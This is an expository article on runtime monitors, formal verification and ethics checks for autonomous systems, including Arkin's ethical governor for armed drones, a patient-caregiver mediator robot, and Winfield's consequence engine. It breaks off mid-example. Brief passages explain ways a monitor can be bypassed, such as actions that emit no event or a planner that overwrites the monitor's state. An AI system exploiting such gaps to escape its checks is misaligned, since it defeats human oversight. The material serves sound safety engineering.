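# Safety and ethics checks in autonomous decision loops: how they are specified, triggered and formally verified

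## The decision loop, where a check can sit, and what it means to verify one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person picking each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones, care robots and software agents that run on language models. They share a cycle called the decision loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, plans or chooses what to do, acts, and then senses again to find out what changed. A car repeats the loop many times a second, while a software agent that books travel goes through it once for every call it makes to an outside service.

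The planner is the part of the loop that chooses. Planners are often large, and many learn their behaviour from data. Nobody can tell by inspecting a trained neural network what it will choose in a new situation. Designers therefore often add a check, a separate component that judges an option, a plan or an action before it takes effect. A check can be much smaller than the planner because it only has to rule out unacceptable ways of doing the job, not work out how to do it. For safety-critical systems, Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, similarly recommends using components that are hard to inspect only for the tasks that need them, and arranging the rest of the system so that their failures do not spread.

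Safety checks guard against collisions and injuries, while ethics checks guard against harm to privacy, dignity or trust. Both work in much the same way. Somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what must or must not happen, and the check compares the system's behaviour with it. Ethical rules are usually harder to write down, because a robot can measure its distance from a person but has no way to measure dignity.

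### Where a check can sit

A hospital robot that delivers supplies to treatment rooms between patients might be forbidden to enter a room until a sensor has reported it empty. Engineers could build this rule into the robot's decision loop at several points.

A check could filter options before the planner chooses. For example, if a robot has four rooms on its list, the check removes the two that no sensor has cleared, and the planner picks from the rest. Some experimental robots also simulate each option first. Care robots governed by social and legal rules narrow the choice at this stage too.

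A check can also evaluate a complete plan before the first step is carried out. This catches problems that arise only when steps are combined. For example, parking in front of a fire door and switching off for the night are each harmless, but a plan that does one after the other is not. The weakness is that the check relies on a forecast, and a patient may have walked into the room by the sixth step. Planners that must choose among plans that all break some rule use this kind of check, as do language-model agents that submit a plan for proof.

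A gate on each action sits between the planner and the motors. It checks the next action immediately before it happens, using the latest sensor readings and a record of what happened earlier. Designs for armed robots use such a gate, and so do language-model agents in which a rule checker examines every tool call, such as a request to send an email or move money.

A check can also correct the planner's output. If the planner outputs a speed of 1.2 metres per second and the check allows 0.5, the robot moves at 0.5. Emergency overrides in aircraft and cars are the extreme case, because the check temporarily controls the vehicle.

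When a system learns by trial and error, a check can limit what it is allowed to try. Without that limit, the robot might have to enter several occupied rooms to learn that it should not.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38 studies of language-model agents partly by when checks happen, and its scheme also allows for checks after execution. A check at that point can find a fault but cannot undo an action such as sending an email.

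### What sets a check off, and what it does then

A check's trigger is the condition that makes it intervene. The simplest trigger is a matching rule, such as one that applies when the next action is "enter" and no "empty" report has come in. A check may instead intervene when a simulation predicts a bad outcome or an estimated risk passes a threshold, such as a 2 percent chance of touching someone. In fast-moving machines, the trigger can be a point of no return. An aircraft heading for a hillside needs no correction until the last moment at which a climb would still clear it, and an earlier correction only annoys the pilot. A person can also trigger a check by pressing a button or refusing to approve an action.

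Thresholds involve a trade-off that rule matching on facts known with certainty does not. A stricter threshold misses fewer dangers but blocks more harmless actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any given information there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses. The designer can get below that rate only by finding better information. The result assumes that blocking an action does not change what the system proposes next, but it often does when agents try again after a refusal.

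Once triggered, a check can block the action, substitute another, rank the options so that the worst come last, ask a person, or hand control to a simpler, trusted fallback behaviour such as "brake and stay in lane". Blocking can be less cautious than it looks. Ray models a blocked action as a step with no outside effect, but a robot that stops in a doorway obstructs anyone behind it with a trolley, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

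### From a rule to a monitor

To reason about such rules, engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for order in time. A run of the system is a sequence of steps, and each basic statement (*enter*, *empty*) is true or false at each step. Five operators do most of the work:

- $\mathsf{G}\,p$, "always": $p$ holds at every step from now on.
- $\mathsf{F}\,p$, "eventually": $p$ holds at some step, now or later.
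- $\mathsf{X}\,p$, "next": $p$ holds at the following step.
- $p\;\mathsf{U}\;q$, "until": $q$ holds at some step, and $p$ holds at every step before it.
- $p\;\mathsf{W}\;q$, "weak until": the same, except that $q$ may never come, in which case $p$ must hold for ever.

Metric versions add a clock, so that $\mathsf{F}_{\le 4}\,p$ means "within four minutes". The robot's rule is then

$$\neg\mathit{enter}\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\mathit{empty}$$

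or "no entering, until an empty report". A catalogue of ready-made formulas, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, lists this shape as "S precedes P". The choice of weak over ordinary "until" matters. With $\mathsf{U}$, a robot that spent its whole life in the corridor outside an occupied room would break the rule, because the report never came.

A runtime monitor is a program that observes the running system and judges whether it still meets a specification. For this rule two states are enough. The monitor starts in *waiting*. An *empty* report moves it to *cleared*, where it stays and accepts everything. In *waiting* it accepts any other event except *enter*, for which there is no transition, and a missing transition means rejection. Here is the monitor on a good trace and a bad one:

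| Step | Good trace | State and verdict | Bad trace | State and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *move* | waiting, inconclusive | *move* | waiting, inconclusive |
| 2 | *empty* | cleared, true | *enter* | no transition, false |
| 3 | *enter* | cleared, true | *empty* | still false |

If the monitor works as a gate, it treats *enter* as a request and blocks it, so the robot on the bad trace never gets through the door. The report at step 3 comes too late to repair anything if the monitor only watches.

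The third verdict, "inconclusive", comes from Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*. They argue that a monitor that can only answer "true" or "false" is misleading. After step 1 the robot has broken no rule, but "true" would suggest that it no longer can. Their monitor answers "true" only when every possible continuation satisfies the formula and "false" only when none does, and it must answer as soon as either condition holds.

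Written this way the rule also has a hole. One *empty* report clears the room for good, even if a patient walks in a minute later. The pattern catalogue offers a repair, which engineers can add to the original formula:

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{occupied} \wedge \neg\mathit{empty}) \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{enter}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{empty})\big)$$

The monitor needs only one more arrow, from *cleared* back to *waiting* when a sensor reports someone inside. It can then never output "true", because a violation always remains possible.

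### What a monitor can enforce

Runtime enforcement monitors a system and also changes what it does so that the specification holds. The theory began with Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which showed that a program that watches another step by step, and can intervene only by terminating it, can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, if a run $\sigma$ violates the property $P$, it has a finite beginning $\sigma'$ that is beyond repair:

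$$\neg P(\sigma)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\,\sigma' \preceq \sigma\;\;\forall\,\tau \succeq \sigma' :\; \neg P(\tau)$$

where $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ means that $\sigma'$ is a beginning of $\sigma$. A liveness property is the opposite kind of requirement, that something good happens in the end. Every finite run, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies it.

Schneider argues that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which follows from three conditions together. First, the monitor observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares runs. Secrecy can be such a requirement, because whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. Second, the monitor cannot use future steps in its decision, and the system might stop at any moment, so the monitor has to reject a bad beginning even if a later step would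 have made it good. Third, if the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Suppose a care robot has the rule that after a fall, it must eventually call for help: $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{fall} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{call})$. If the robot has not called ten minutes after a fall, or even ten hours after, it still might, so the run does not yet violate the rule. A halting monitor therefore never has grounds to halt the robot. Halting it anyway would make matters worse, because a stopped robot cannot call for help. In Schneider's own example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serve the customer, but it cannot make the seller serve.

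Adding a deadline to the rule, $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{fall} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{\le 4}\,\mathit{call})$, makes it a safety property, because once more than four minutes have passed after a fall without a call, nothing can undo the violation. Yet a monitor that can only halt the system still cannot enforce it. Schneider had noticed that some safety properties cannot be enforced this way because a monitor cannot stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this precise by separating events the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of its example rules, "No login for three time units after a failure", is enforceable because the monitor can refuse the login that would break it. Another, "Deliver within three time units of a request", is not. The monitor has to accept a request followed by three clock ticks, since a delivery may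 still come in time, and it cannot refuse the fourth tick, which violates the rule. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a safety property only if each violation comes from a step it can prevent.

What the care robot needs is a monitor that can act. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, worked out in 2005 what such a monitor gains. Their edit automata can suppress an action the system attempts and insert an action it did not attempt. They ask two things of any enforcer. It must be sound, meaning that whatever comes out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run alone if the run already obeys. (Without transparency the problem is trivial: a monitor that blocks everything breaks no safety rule.)

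An edit automaton gets its extra power from holding back a program's actions while letting the program carry on as if they had gone through. Suppose a program that acts must eventually write an audit record. The automaton withholds the program's actions until the record arrives, then releases them all together. If the record never arrives, the actions never take effect. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property, one where an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid ("reasonable" means that a program can decide whether a finite run is valid, and that doing nothing is valid). These include all reasonable safety properties and some liveness properties. They exclude others, such as the rule that a program with two or more resources must eventually close every resource it opens. Such a program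 can overlap its use of the resources forever, so that each one gets closed but at least one is always open after the start.

The pretence does not work in physical systems. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot feign sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to have sent it. The same applies to a robot arm's movement or a patient's fall. Ray proves that gates that must decide before an irreversible action lose most of the extra power and enforce only safety properties, even if they can substitute one action for another. Such a gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot reverse a payment once made, and blocking the payment would interfere with a run that was about to comply.

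A monitor can still insert a missing action in the physical world if it has its own means of acting. To call for help when the robot's radio is broken, for example, it needs a separate radio. It also needs a deadline. If the robot only has to call "eventually", the monitor can never tell whether the robot was about to call anyway. If the robot has to call "within four minutes", the monitor can leave it alone until just before the time runs out. EnfGuard, a tool that Hublet, Lima and colleagues present in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, works this way. It keeps a queue of obligations with their deadlines, removes each one that the system fulfils, and causes the missing event itself when a deadline is about to pass. It does not have to wait for the system to act first, which matters if the system has frozen. On their benchmarks, it kept up with between 1,000 and 10,000 events a second.

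### Ways to verify a system before it runs

A monitor judges one run while it happens. The older methods of formal verification try to establish beforehand that all runs will be acceptable.

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for a violation of a specification. The tool turns the negation of the specification into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate it, combines the automaton with the model, and looks for a run that both allow. If it finds one, it gives the engineer that run, step by step, as a counterexample. A crude model of the delivery robot has three yes-or-no facts (inside the room, report received, monitor in *cleared*), so it has at most eight states, few enough to check by hand. Adding thirty more yes-or-no facts multiplies that maximum by about a billion. This growth is called state explosion.

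Theorem proving derives a property by logical steps that a computer checks. Here the engineer would look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. One candidate is "If the robot is in the room, the monitor is in *cleared*." The robot starts outside, and the only event that puts it inside is *enter*, which the monitor accepts only in *cleared*. The original monitor never leaves that state, so the proof is complete and covers runs of any length. If the transition back to *waiting* is added, the invariant fails because a patient may follow the robot in. The engineer then has to find a weaker invariant about the moment of entry, and finding the right one is usually the hard part of theorem proving.

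A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. Suppose the robot must move at 0.3 metres per second or less when a person is within two metres, and at 0.5 or more when it is clearing a closing lift door. If a person stands by the closing door, the robot's speed $v$ must satisfy both $v \le 0.3$ and $v \ge 0.5$. The solver reports that no such speed exists, so the engineers know that the rules conflict and in which situation. Anyone would spot this conflict between two short rules, but people miss such conflicts among two hundred.

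These methods can be applied to the planner if it is built as a BDI agent, a program whose choices are written in terms of explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). In a typical rule, the agent adopts the plan of entering room 12 if its goal is to deliver there and its beliefs include "room 12 is empty". A model checker can feed the program every combination of incoming sensor reports and confirm that it never adopts the plan without the belief. This result holds whatever happens in the hospital, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. Luckcuck calls such rule-based programs relatively easy to inspect, but notes that someone has to write all the rules and that recognising a patient in a camera image does not reduce to rules of this kind.

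### Consistent rules, a correct monitor, a safe system

A statement like "the robot's safety rules have been formally verified" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Verifying a check can mean showing that its rules are consistent, so that the robot always has at least one permitted action. An SMT solver or a model checker can determine this from the rules alone. Even a rulebook whose only rule is "never move" would pass, because staying still is always permitted.

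Another thing to prove is that the monitor implements the rules, meaning that its verdict agrees with the formula for every sequence of events. For the two-state monitor, this only requires checking a handful of transitions. But the proof is about events, and something has to connect events to what the machine does. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works as intended only if the event "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep inside the system. Suppose the delivery robot's software produces *enter* when the planner issues a go-to-room command, but the robot also rolls backwards into rooms while docking. The monitor receives no event when the robot enters a room this way, so it can't apply the rules, even though the proof is still correct. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, by Hublet, Basin and colleagues,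 treats this wiring as a separate task, in which developers must make sure that actions report the right events. Schneider adds that the monitor has to be isolated. If the planner can overwrite the variable that holds *waiting* or *cleared*, the monitor can't enforce the rules.

The strongest claim is that the whole system is safe in the world. This depends on facts that a proof about the monitor doesn't cover, such as whether a room reported as empty is actually empty. In the corresponding theorem, Ray claims only that a gate enforces its policy relative to fixed predicates, which are the yes-or-no facts it receives from elsewhere. If the sensor reports "empty" for one in a hundred occupied rooms, and the robot visits fifty occupied rooms a day, it will enter a room with a patient inside about every two days, even if the monitor works correctly.

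The rules also may not match what people meant. Software engineers distinguish verification, checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, checking that it is the product people need. Translating an English sentence into a formula is partly a matter of validation. Language models often get this translation wrong, and a monitor built from a faulty translation will enforce the error. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of machine translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning of the original.

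The model also differs from the place where the robot works. Luckcuck calls this difference the reality gap and ranks it as arguably the biggest external challenge for verifying autonomous systems. Crude models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a field test of one robot that found 33 bugs, and a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of them. This is encouraging for finding software bugs, but it is weaker evidence that simulation can reveal problems caused by patients who behave in ways nobody included in it.

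Another monitor can cover some of the gap. Leucker and Schallhart observe that proofs often rest on assumptions about the environment, and that a system can test those assumptions while it runs. If the proof about the delivery robot assumes a sensor report at least once a second, this added monitor can stop the robot if more than a second passes without one. It does not check whether the reports that do arrive are true.

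## Armed robots: Arkin's ethical governor

An ethical governor sits between an armed robot's control software and its weapons and blocks shots that would break the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it with students on a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, write that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first program that reasons explicitly about ethics. The name comes from James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within set limits.

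Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe the governor as an add-on component. The robot's behavioural controller turns sensor readings into proposed responses, and any lethal response must pass through the governor before it reaches the weapons. The governor can allow the shot, change the weapon and the point of release, or replace the shot with a "null response", which in the prototype means that the aircraft carries on with its mission. The governor also reports which rule stopped the shot, so that the planning software or a human commander can find another course of action.

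### From evidence to permission

The governor applies its rules to information from the robot's perception system, which gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the classification is. Each mission has its own certainty threshold. The robot may not attack an object if the certainty is below that threshold, though it can manoeuvre to get a better look.

An evidence generator combines these classifications with maps, mission orders and outside intelligence to produce yes-or-no statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks). It recomputes these statements each time the controller proposes an action.

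The rules come from two places. The laws of war, meaning treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, supply prohibitions that hold on every mission, and changing them takes the permission of two people. The rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions on when its forces may use force, supply further prohibitions and also obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged." Every rule has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical formula for the machine. The formula for the rule protecting cultural property is

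$$\mathit{TargetDiscriminated} \;\wedge\; \mathit{TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark}$$

where "discriminated" means identified with enough certainty. If both statements are true, the prohibition applies.

The governor permits lethal force only if all active prohibitions are false and at least one active obligation is true:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{c \,\in\, C_{\mathrm{Forbidden}}} \neg c\Big)\;\wedge\;\Big(\bigvee_{c \,\in\, C_{\mathrm{Obligate}}} c\Big)$$

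The governor applies this test to a shot only if the target has been sufficiently discriminated, the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. A shot that passes must then pass a proportionality test.

The second half of the formula makes the rule stricter than a list of prohibitions. A companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), argues that a lethal action must be both permissible and required by the mission. If the orders don't cover lone trucks, the robot may not attack one, even if the attack would be lawful. An obligation alone doesn't cause the robot to fire, because the governor only approves or rejects shots that the controller has proposed.

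This arrangement avoids deadlocks between obligations and prohibitions, a common problem with rulebooks, because the governor tests prohibitions before any obligation to attack and holding fire is always allowed. The governor can also enforce the rule by blocking alone, because every violation would be a shot that it can stop.

### Choosing a weapon

The proportionality test checks whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the target's military importance. The prototype grades importance from 1 to 5. At level 1 it allows no collateral damage, at level 2 low damage, at levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and at level 5 even high damage.

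The search starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program finds every release position from which that weapon would do so and discards those that violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the total casualties and structural damage, which Arkin and colleagues call "carnage", and it keeps the position with the least carnage. If that still exceeds what the target's level allows, the program moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. When no weapons remain, it blocks the attack.

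The design follows Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely to avoid intending them. The search only partly achieves this, because it stops at the first weapon that passes without checking whether a less destructive one would also pass.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, fighters gather in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack, and the evidence generator produces four relevant statements: the target is in the kill zone, it is discriminated, it is a muster (a gathering of soldiers), and it is near a cultural landmark. The target's location in the kill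 zone breaks no rule, since the rules of engagement forbid attacks outside the zone. But the second and fourth statements together make the cultural-property formula true. Because one true prohibition is enough to rule out an attack, the governor blocks it without considering obligations or weapons, and reports the rule responsible.

The second scenario gets as far as the proportionality test. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out every attack, and the obligation to engage convoys is true. The drone carries Hellfire missiles and GBU-12 bombs, to which the designers gave invented figures:

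| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

The program rejects release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chooses one where the bomb damages neither but may kill the people in the taxi. That risk is acceptable at the convoy's importance level of 2. The program would have tried the Hellfire only if the bomb had failed the test.

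The group later added a component that responds when estimates like these prove wrong. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call it the ethical adaptor in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, their 2012 overview of the project. After each attack, it compares the damage observed with the damage predicted. If the harm was greater than predicted, the adaptor raises a number labelled "guilt", which can only go up during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As the number passes successive thresholds, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. In one simulation, the robot predicted that a bomb would harm no civilians, but it killed two. The designers chose the weights in the guilt formula arbitrarily. The formula also scales guilt down on militarily important missions, so the same two deaths would restrict the robot less on those missions.

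### Overrides and responsibility

An operator can reverse the governor's decision. One person can stop a shot that the governor has allowed, without giving a reason, as with an emergency stop. Allowing a shot that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The interface shows the operator each rule that the shot would break, with the reasoning, and the operator must tick them off one at a time. The system then sends a record to military lawyers and, in the design, to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues hope that knowing this will make people reconsider. They also say that it may be wise to leave out the option to allow forbidden shots, so that the system can err only by not firing.

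The override acts as an exclusive "or", so it flips the governor's setting, whatever it is. This would be dangerous in an emergency stop if one button both granted and withdrew permission. If the governor withdrew permission just before the operator pressed the button, the press would restore it. The two-person rule prevents this.

Responsibility also has to be assigned before launch. A program called the responsibility advisor checks the operator's identity and training date, then presents the mission's obligations one by one, with related cases from the news. It also shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator types their name to authorise the mission.

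The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could justly be blamed for a war crime such a weapon committed. Arkin and colleagues reply that people can explicitly accept responsibility at every stage, including when they write the rules and translate them into code. They concede that it would be naive to think this solves everything. Andreas Matthias had raised the related problem that operators cannot predict machines that learn. Arkin and colleagues respond by keeping opaque learning methods out of the ethical components and showing operators any change in the rules between missions.

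A typed name proves that someone accepted responsibility, but Sparrow asked whether it would be fair to hold them to it. If the perception system mistakes a wedding party for a muster, the operator who agreed to a rule about musters could not have foreseen the mistake. An article from NDU Press (2020), the US National Defense University's publisher, discusses this "responsibility gap". It concludes that the objections to military AI do not show it to be inherently evil, but that its use creates its own moral hazards.

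### What the simulations tested

All of this ran in MissionLab, the group's simulation software. The scenarios showed that the program could carry out its steps and reach the intended answer in situations its designers had constructed. The responsibility advisor had an even smaller test, in which an experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on screen for two missions.

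The group did not formally prove that the program follows the permission rule for every combination of statements, although the rule is simple enough that a model checker could probably do so. Such a proof would still depend on accurate inputs, just as the proof about the delivery robot's monitor does.

Arkin's group called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" in its 2009 report, and said in its 2012 overview that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The cemetery scenario therefore tested whether the governor protects a cemetery it has on record, which is much easier than recognising one.

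Missing information also has opposite effects on different rules. If the robot can't identify the target, it holds fire. But if a cemetery is missing from the map, no statement about a landmark appears, so the prohibition evaluates to false and nothing stops the attack. In slides for the ASU College of Law (2013), Wendell Wallach, a writer on machine ethics, raised the general problem that a system has to recognise that it is in an ethically significant situation before its rules can help.

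In reply, Arkin argues in a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, that robots may eventually identify targets better than soldiers under fire, because they can combine more sensors and feel no fear or anger. His strongest reason, which doesn't depend on better sensors, is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when uncertain, where a soldier might shoot first. That supports a high certainty threshold, but it doesn't show that the certainty figures are reliable. Arkin thought at the time that battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away".

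### Can the laws of war be written as code?

Proportionality is harder to encode than a ban on attacking hospitals. The Simons Center's (2026) collection of papers on military ethics lists it with discrimination and responsibility among the criteria for just conduct in war, and describes it as "appropriate force". The governor replaces that phrase with a table of five importance levels and four grades of damage. Somebody has to decide that a convoy is a 2 and that a taxi's passengers are "low" damage. Most of the moral judgement is in those decisions, which the program uses without checking. Even for the rule about landmarks, someone has to decide how close counts as near.

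Arkin has taken both sides on whether the rules are clear enough for simple logic to handle. The 2012 overview says they are, because the laws of war and rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. The UN chapter says that ethical rules and codes are usually abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict. The two views can be reconciled for the clearest prohibitions, but the damage table fits the second much better. Arkin and colleagues call the table's values purely hypothetical, which is fair for a prototype but leaves open whether any set of values would be acceptable.

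Some critics object that obeying rules is not moral judgement. Dennis and Fisher note that most systems of this kind only veto or rank what another program proposes, and they argue that ethical machines will sometimes need to suggest actions themselves. A governor that blocks an attack on a village cannot propose that the robot warn the villagers. It can request a new plan, but the planner may have no ethical rules to guide it.

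Arkin argues that a robot that reliably obeyed the law would behave better than many soldiers do, though Arkin also says in the UN chapter that such machines are unlikely to be moral agents any time soon. Critics object that the robot lacks compassion. Arkin and colleagues answer that the law already contains much of it, because it protects civilians and the wounded. This answer covers the mercy that the law requires, but not that of a soldier who could lawfully fire and chooses not to. Whether losing that mercy makes autonomous killing wrong in itself is a separate dispute. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a person or a machine does the killing.

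### A governor for patients and caregivers

The design's second use was in health care, and there the governor had to do more than forbid. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face so that it no longer shows emotion, and caregivers may misread the patient as cold or uninterested. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, a 2015 paper, designed a robot that sits in on their conversations and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk. It keeps the evidence generator but replaces the constraints with if-then rules, each leading to a response:

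| Problem | Trigger | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | Suggests calming down, with a lowering gesture |
| Foul language | Number of offensive words passes a limit | Same |
| Interrupting | Patient talks over the caregiver, apart from sounds like "uh-huh" | Same |
| Withdrawal | Patient stays quiet for too long | Asks whether the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
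| Leaving | Seat sensor registers nobody for too long | Asks the patient to come back, and points to the seat |
| Danger | Situation matches a risk on record | Says it isn't safe and asks everyone to stop |

If several rules apply at once, safety comes first. The robot speaks only the line for the most urgent problem, but can add gestures for the others if they don't conflict. It also keeps a short history, and if one response hasn't ended the problem, it tries a different response. Unlike the weapons governor, it has no control over the behaviour it judges, so it can interrupt an argument but can't force it to end.

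In a modest evaluation, an occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's reviewed the rules and warned that some responses might seem to blame the patient. The worry was reasonable, since the rules about anger came from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse. Shim and Arkin revised the responses. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes how the group later put the governor on a humanoid robot, showed videos of its interventions to people aged 60 or over, and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately.

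A more basic problem with the triggers is that every rule except the one about danger applies only to the patient's behavior, although the robot is meant to protect the dignity of both people. A caregiver who shouts or keeps interrupting triggers none of them. Shim describes a separate component that partly addresses this by looking for moments when the patient is ashamed or embarrassed and the caregiver responds with too little empathy. This component has to estimate the patient's feelings even though the patient's face no longer shows them.

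## Robots that simulate each action before choosing it

Unlike Arkin's governors, which apply rules to the current situation, a consequence engine runs a fast simulation of each action available to the robot, scores the predicted result for everyone involved, and lets through only the actions with the best results. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, designed one for a case in which someone would get hurt if the robot merely avoided doing harm itself.

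In their example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole in the ground that only the robot can sense. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible actions and gives the robot and the person each a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Robot | Human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot avoids the hole, human falls in |
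| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

A simple rule then selects among the actions. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine outputs the actions that are safe for the robot, and the robot continues towards its own goal. The same applies if the human will fall in whatever the robot does. If the human's safety depends on the robot's choice, the engine outputs the actions with the lowest score for the human. Here that leaves only "ahead right", so the robot deliberately causes a minor collision to prevent a fall.

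The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it. It intervenes in the controller's choice of action when it predicts that the possible actions would lead to different outcomes for the human.

### Trials with one human and with two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled research robots. One e-puck carried the engine, and another played the human. The "hole" was a virtual square 60 centimetres wide. The e-puck playing the human could not sense the hole and drove straight at it, but it had ordinary collision avoidance, so the first robot could divert it by getting in its way.

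The engine ran on a laptop and started a new cycle every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle allowed roughly 300 seconds of simulated time. That was enough to test about 30 actions, looking ten seconds ahead for each, so the designers used a 6 by 5 grid of points covering the area around the hole and the goal as the possible moves. Because there were so many moves, they replaced the hand-written table with a numerical score. One term in the score favoured moves towards the robot's goal. A stronger term, active only when the simulation showed someone in danger, favoured moves towards that person.

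With one human, the robot succeeded in every run. It left its route, deflected the other robot and then resumed its journey. It did much worse when a second human was added at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, it saved one human 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The 14 failures are odd because the robot had time to save one human. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that the videos show the robot "dithering". It started towards one human, turned round when the next cycle favoured the other, and ended up too late to save either. The successes depended largely on noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so sometimes the engine detected danger to one human slightly earlier, and the robot was already committed to saving that human when the other came into danger.

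The group had deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties, partly because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it, and partly to test a balanced dilemma. A reader of the post pointed out that robots in an Isaac Asimov novel handle an exact tie by choosing at random and then sticking to the choice. That commitment is the important part, because each half-second decision in a dithering run can be the best available at that moment, even though together they save nobody. A proof that every decision is correct would therefore not rule out dithering.

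### An engine that a model checker can search

The trials covered 33 runs, and the robot could behave differently from slightly different starting positions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) therefore rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could search exhaustively. The new version was written in a small declarative language, in which the programmer states the priorities and a fixed procedure applies them.

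The engine keeps a list $A$ of the actions currently available, a list $An$ of those actions with their predicted outcomes, and a list $SA$ of the actions it has selected. The programmer supplies two things: $EP$, the actors in order of priority, and $f_{ES}$, which gives each outcome a number for its severity. Two operational rules do the work. The rule "Model Applicable Actions" calls the simulator for every action and records what would happen to each actor:

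$$An' = \{\langle a, os\rangle \mid a \in A \,\wedge\, os = \xi.\mathit{model}(a)\}$$

where $\xi$ is the environment that contains the simulator and $os$ is the list of outcomes. "Evaluating Outcomes" then filters the actions. Write $\mathrm{sev}_h(a)$ for the total severity of everything that action $a$ is predicted to do to actor $h$. For one actor, the filter keeps the actions with the lowest total:

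$$f_{me}(h, A) = \{a \in A \mid \forall a' \in A:\; \mathrm{sev}_h(a) \le \mathrm{sev}_h(a')\}$$

The full filter applies this to the first actor on the priority list, passes the survivors to the next actor, and stops when the list is empty:

$$f_{ep}([\,], A) = A \qquad\qquad f_{ep}(h{::}T, A) = f_{ep}(T,\, f_{me}(h, A))$$

Here $h{::}T$ means a list whose first member is $h$ and whose remainder is $T$. (These versions leave out $An$ and $f_{ES}$, which stay the same throughout.)

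Suppose the priority list puts the human first and the robot second, and the robot has three options. It can stand still, step in early, or step in at the edge of the hole, where it will bump into the person and then fall in itself.

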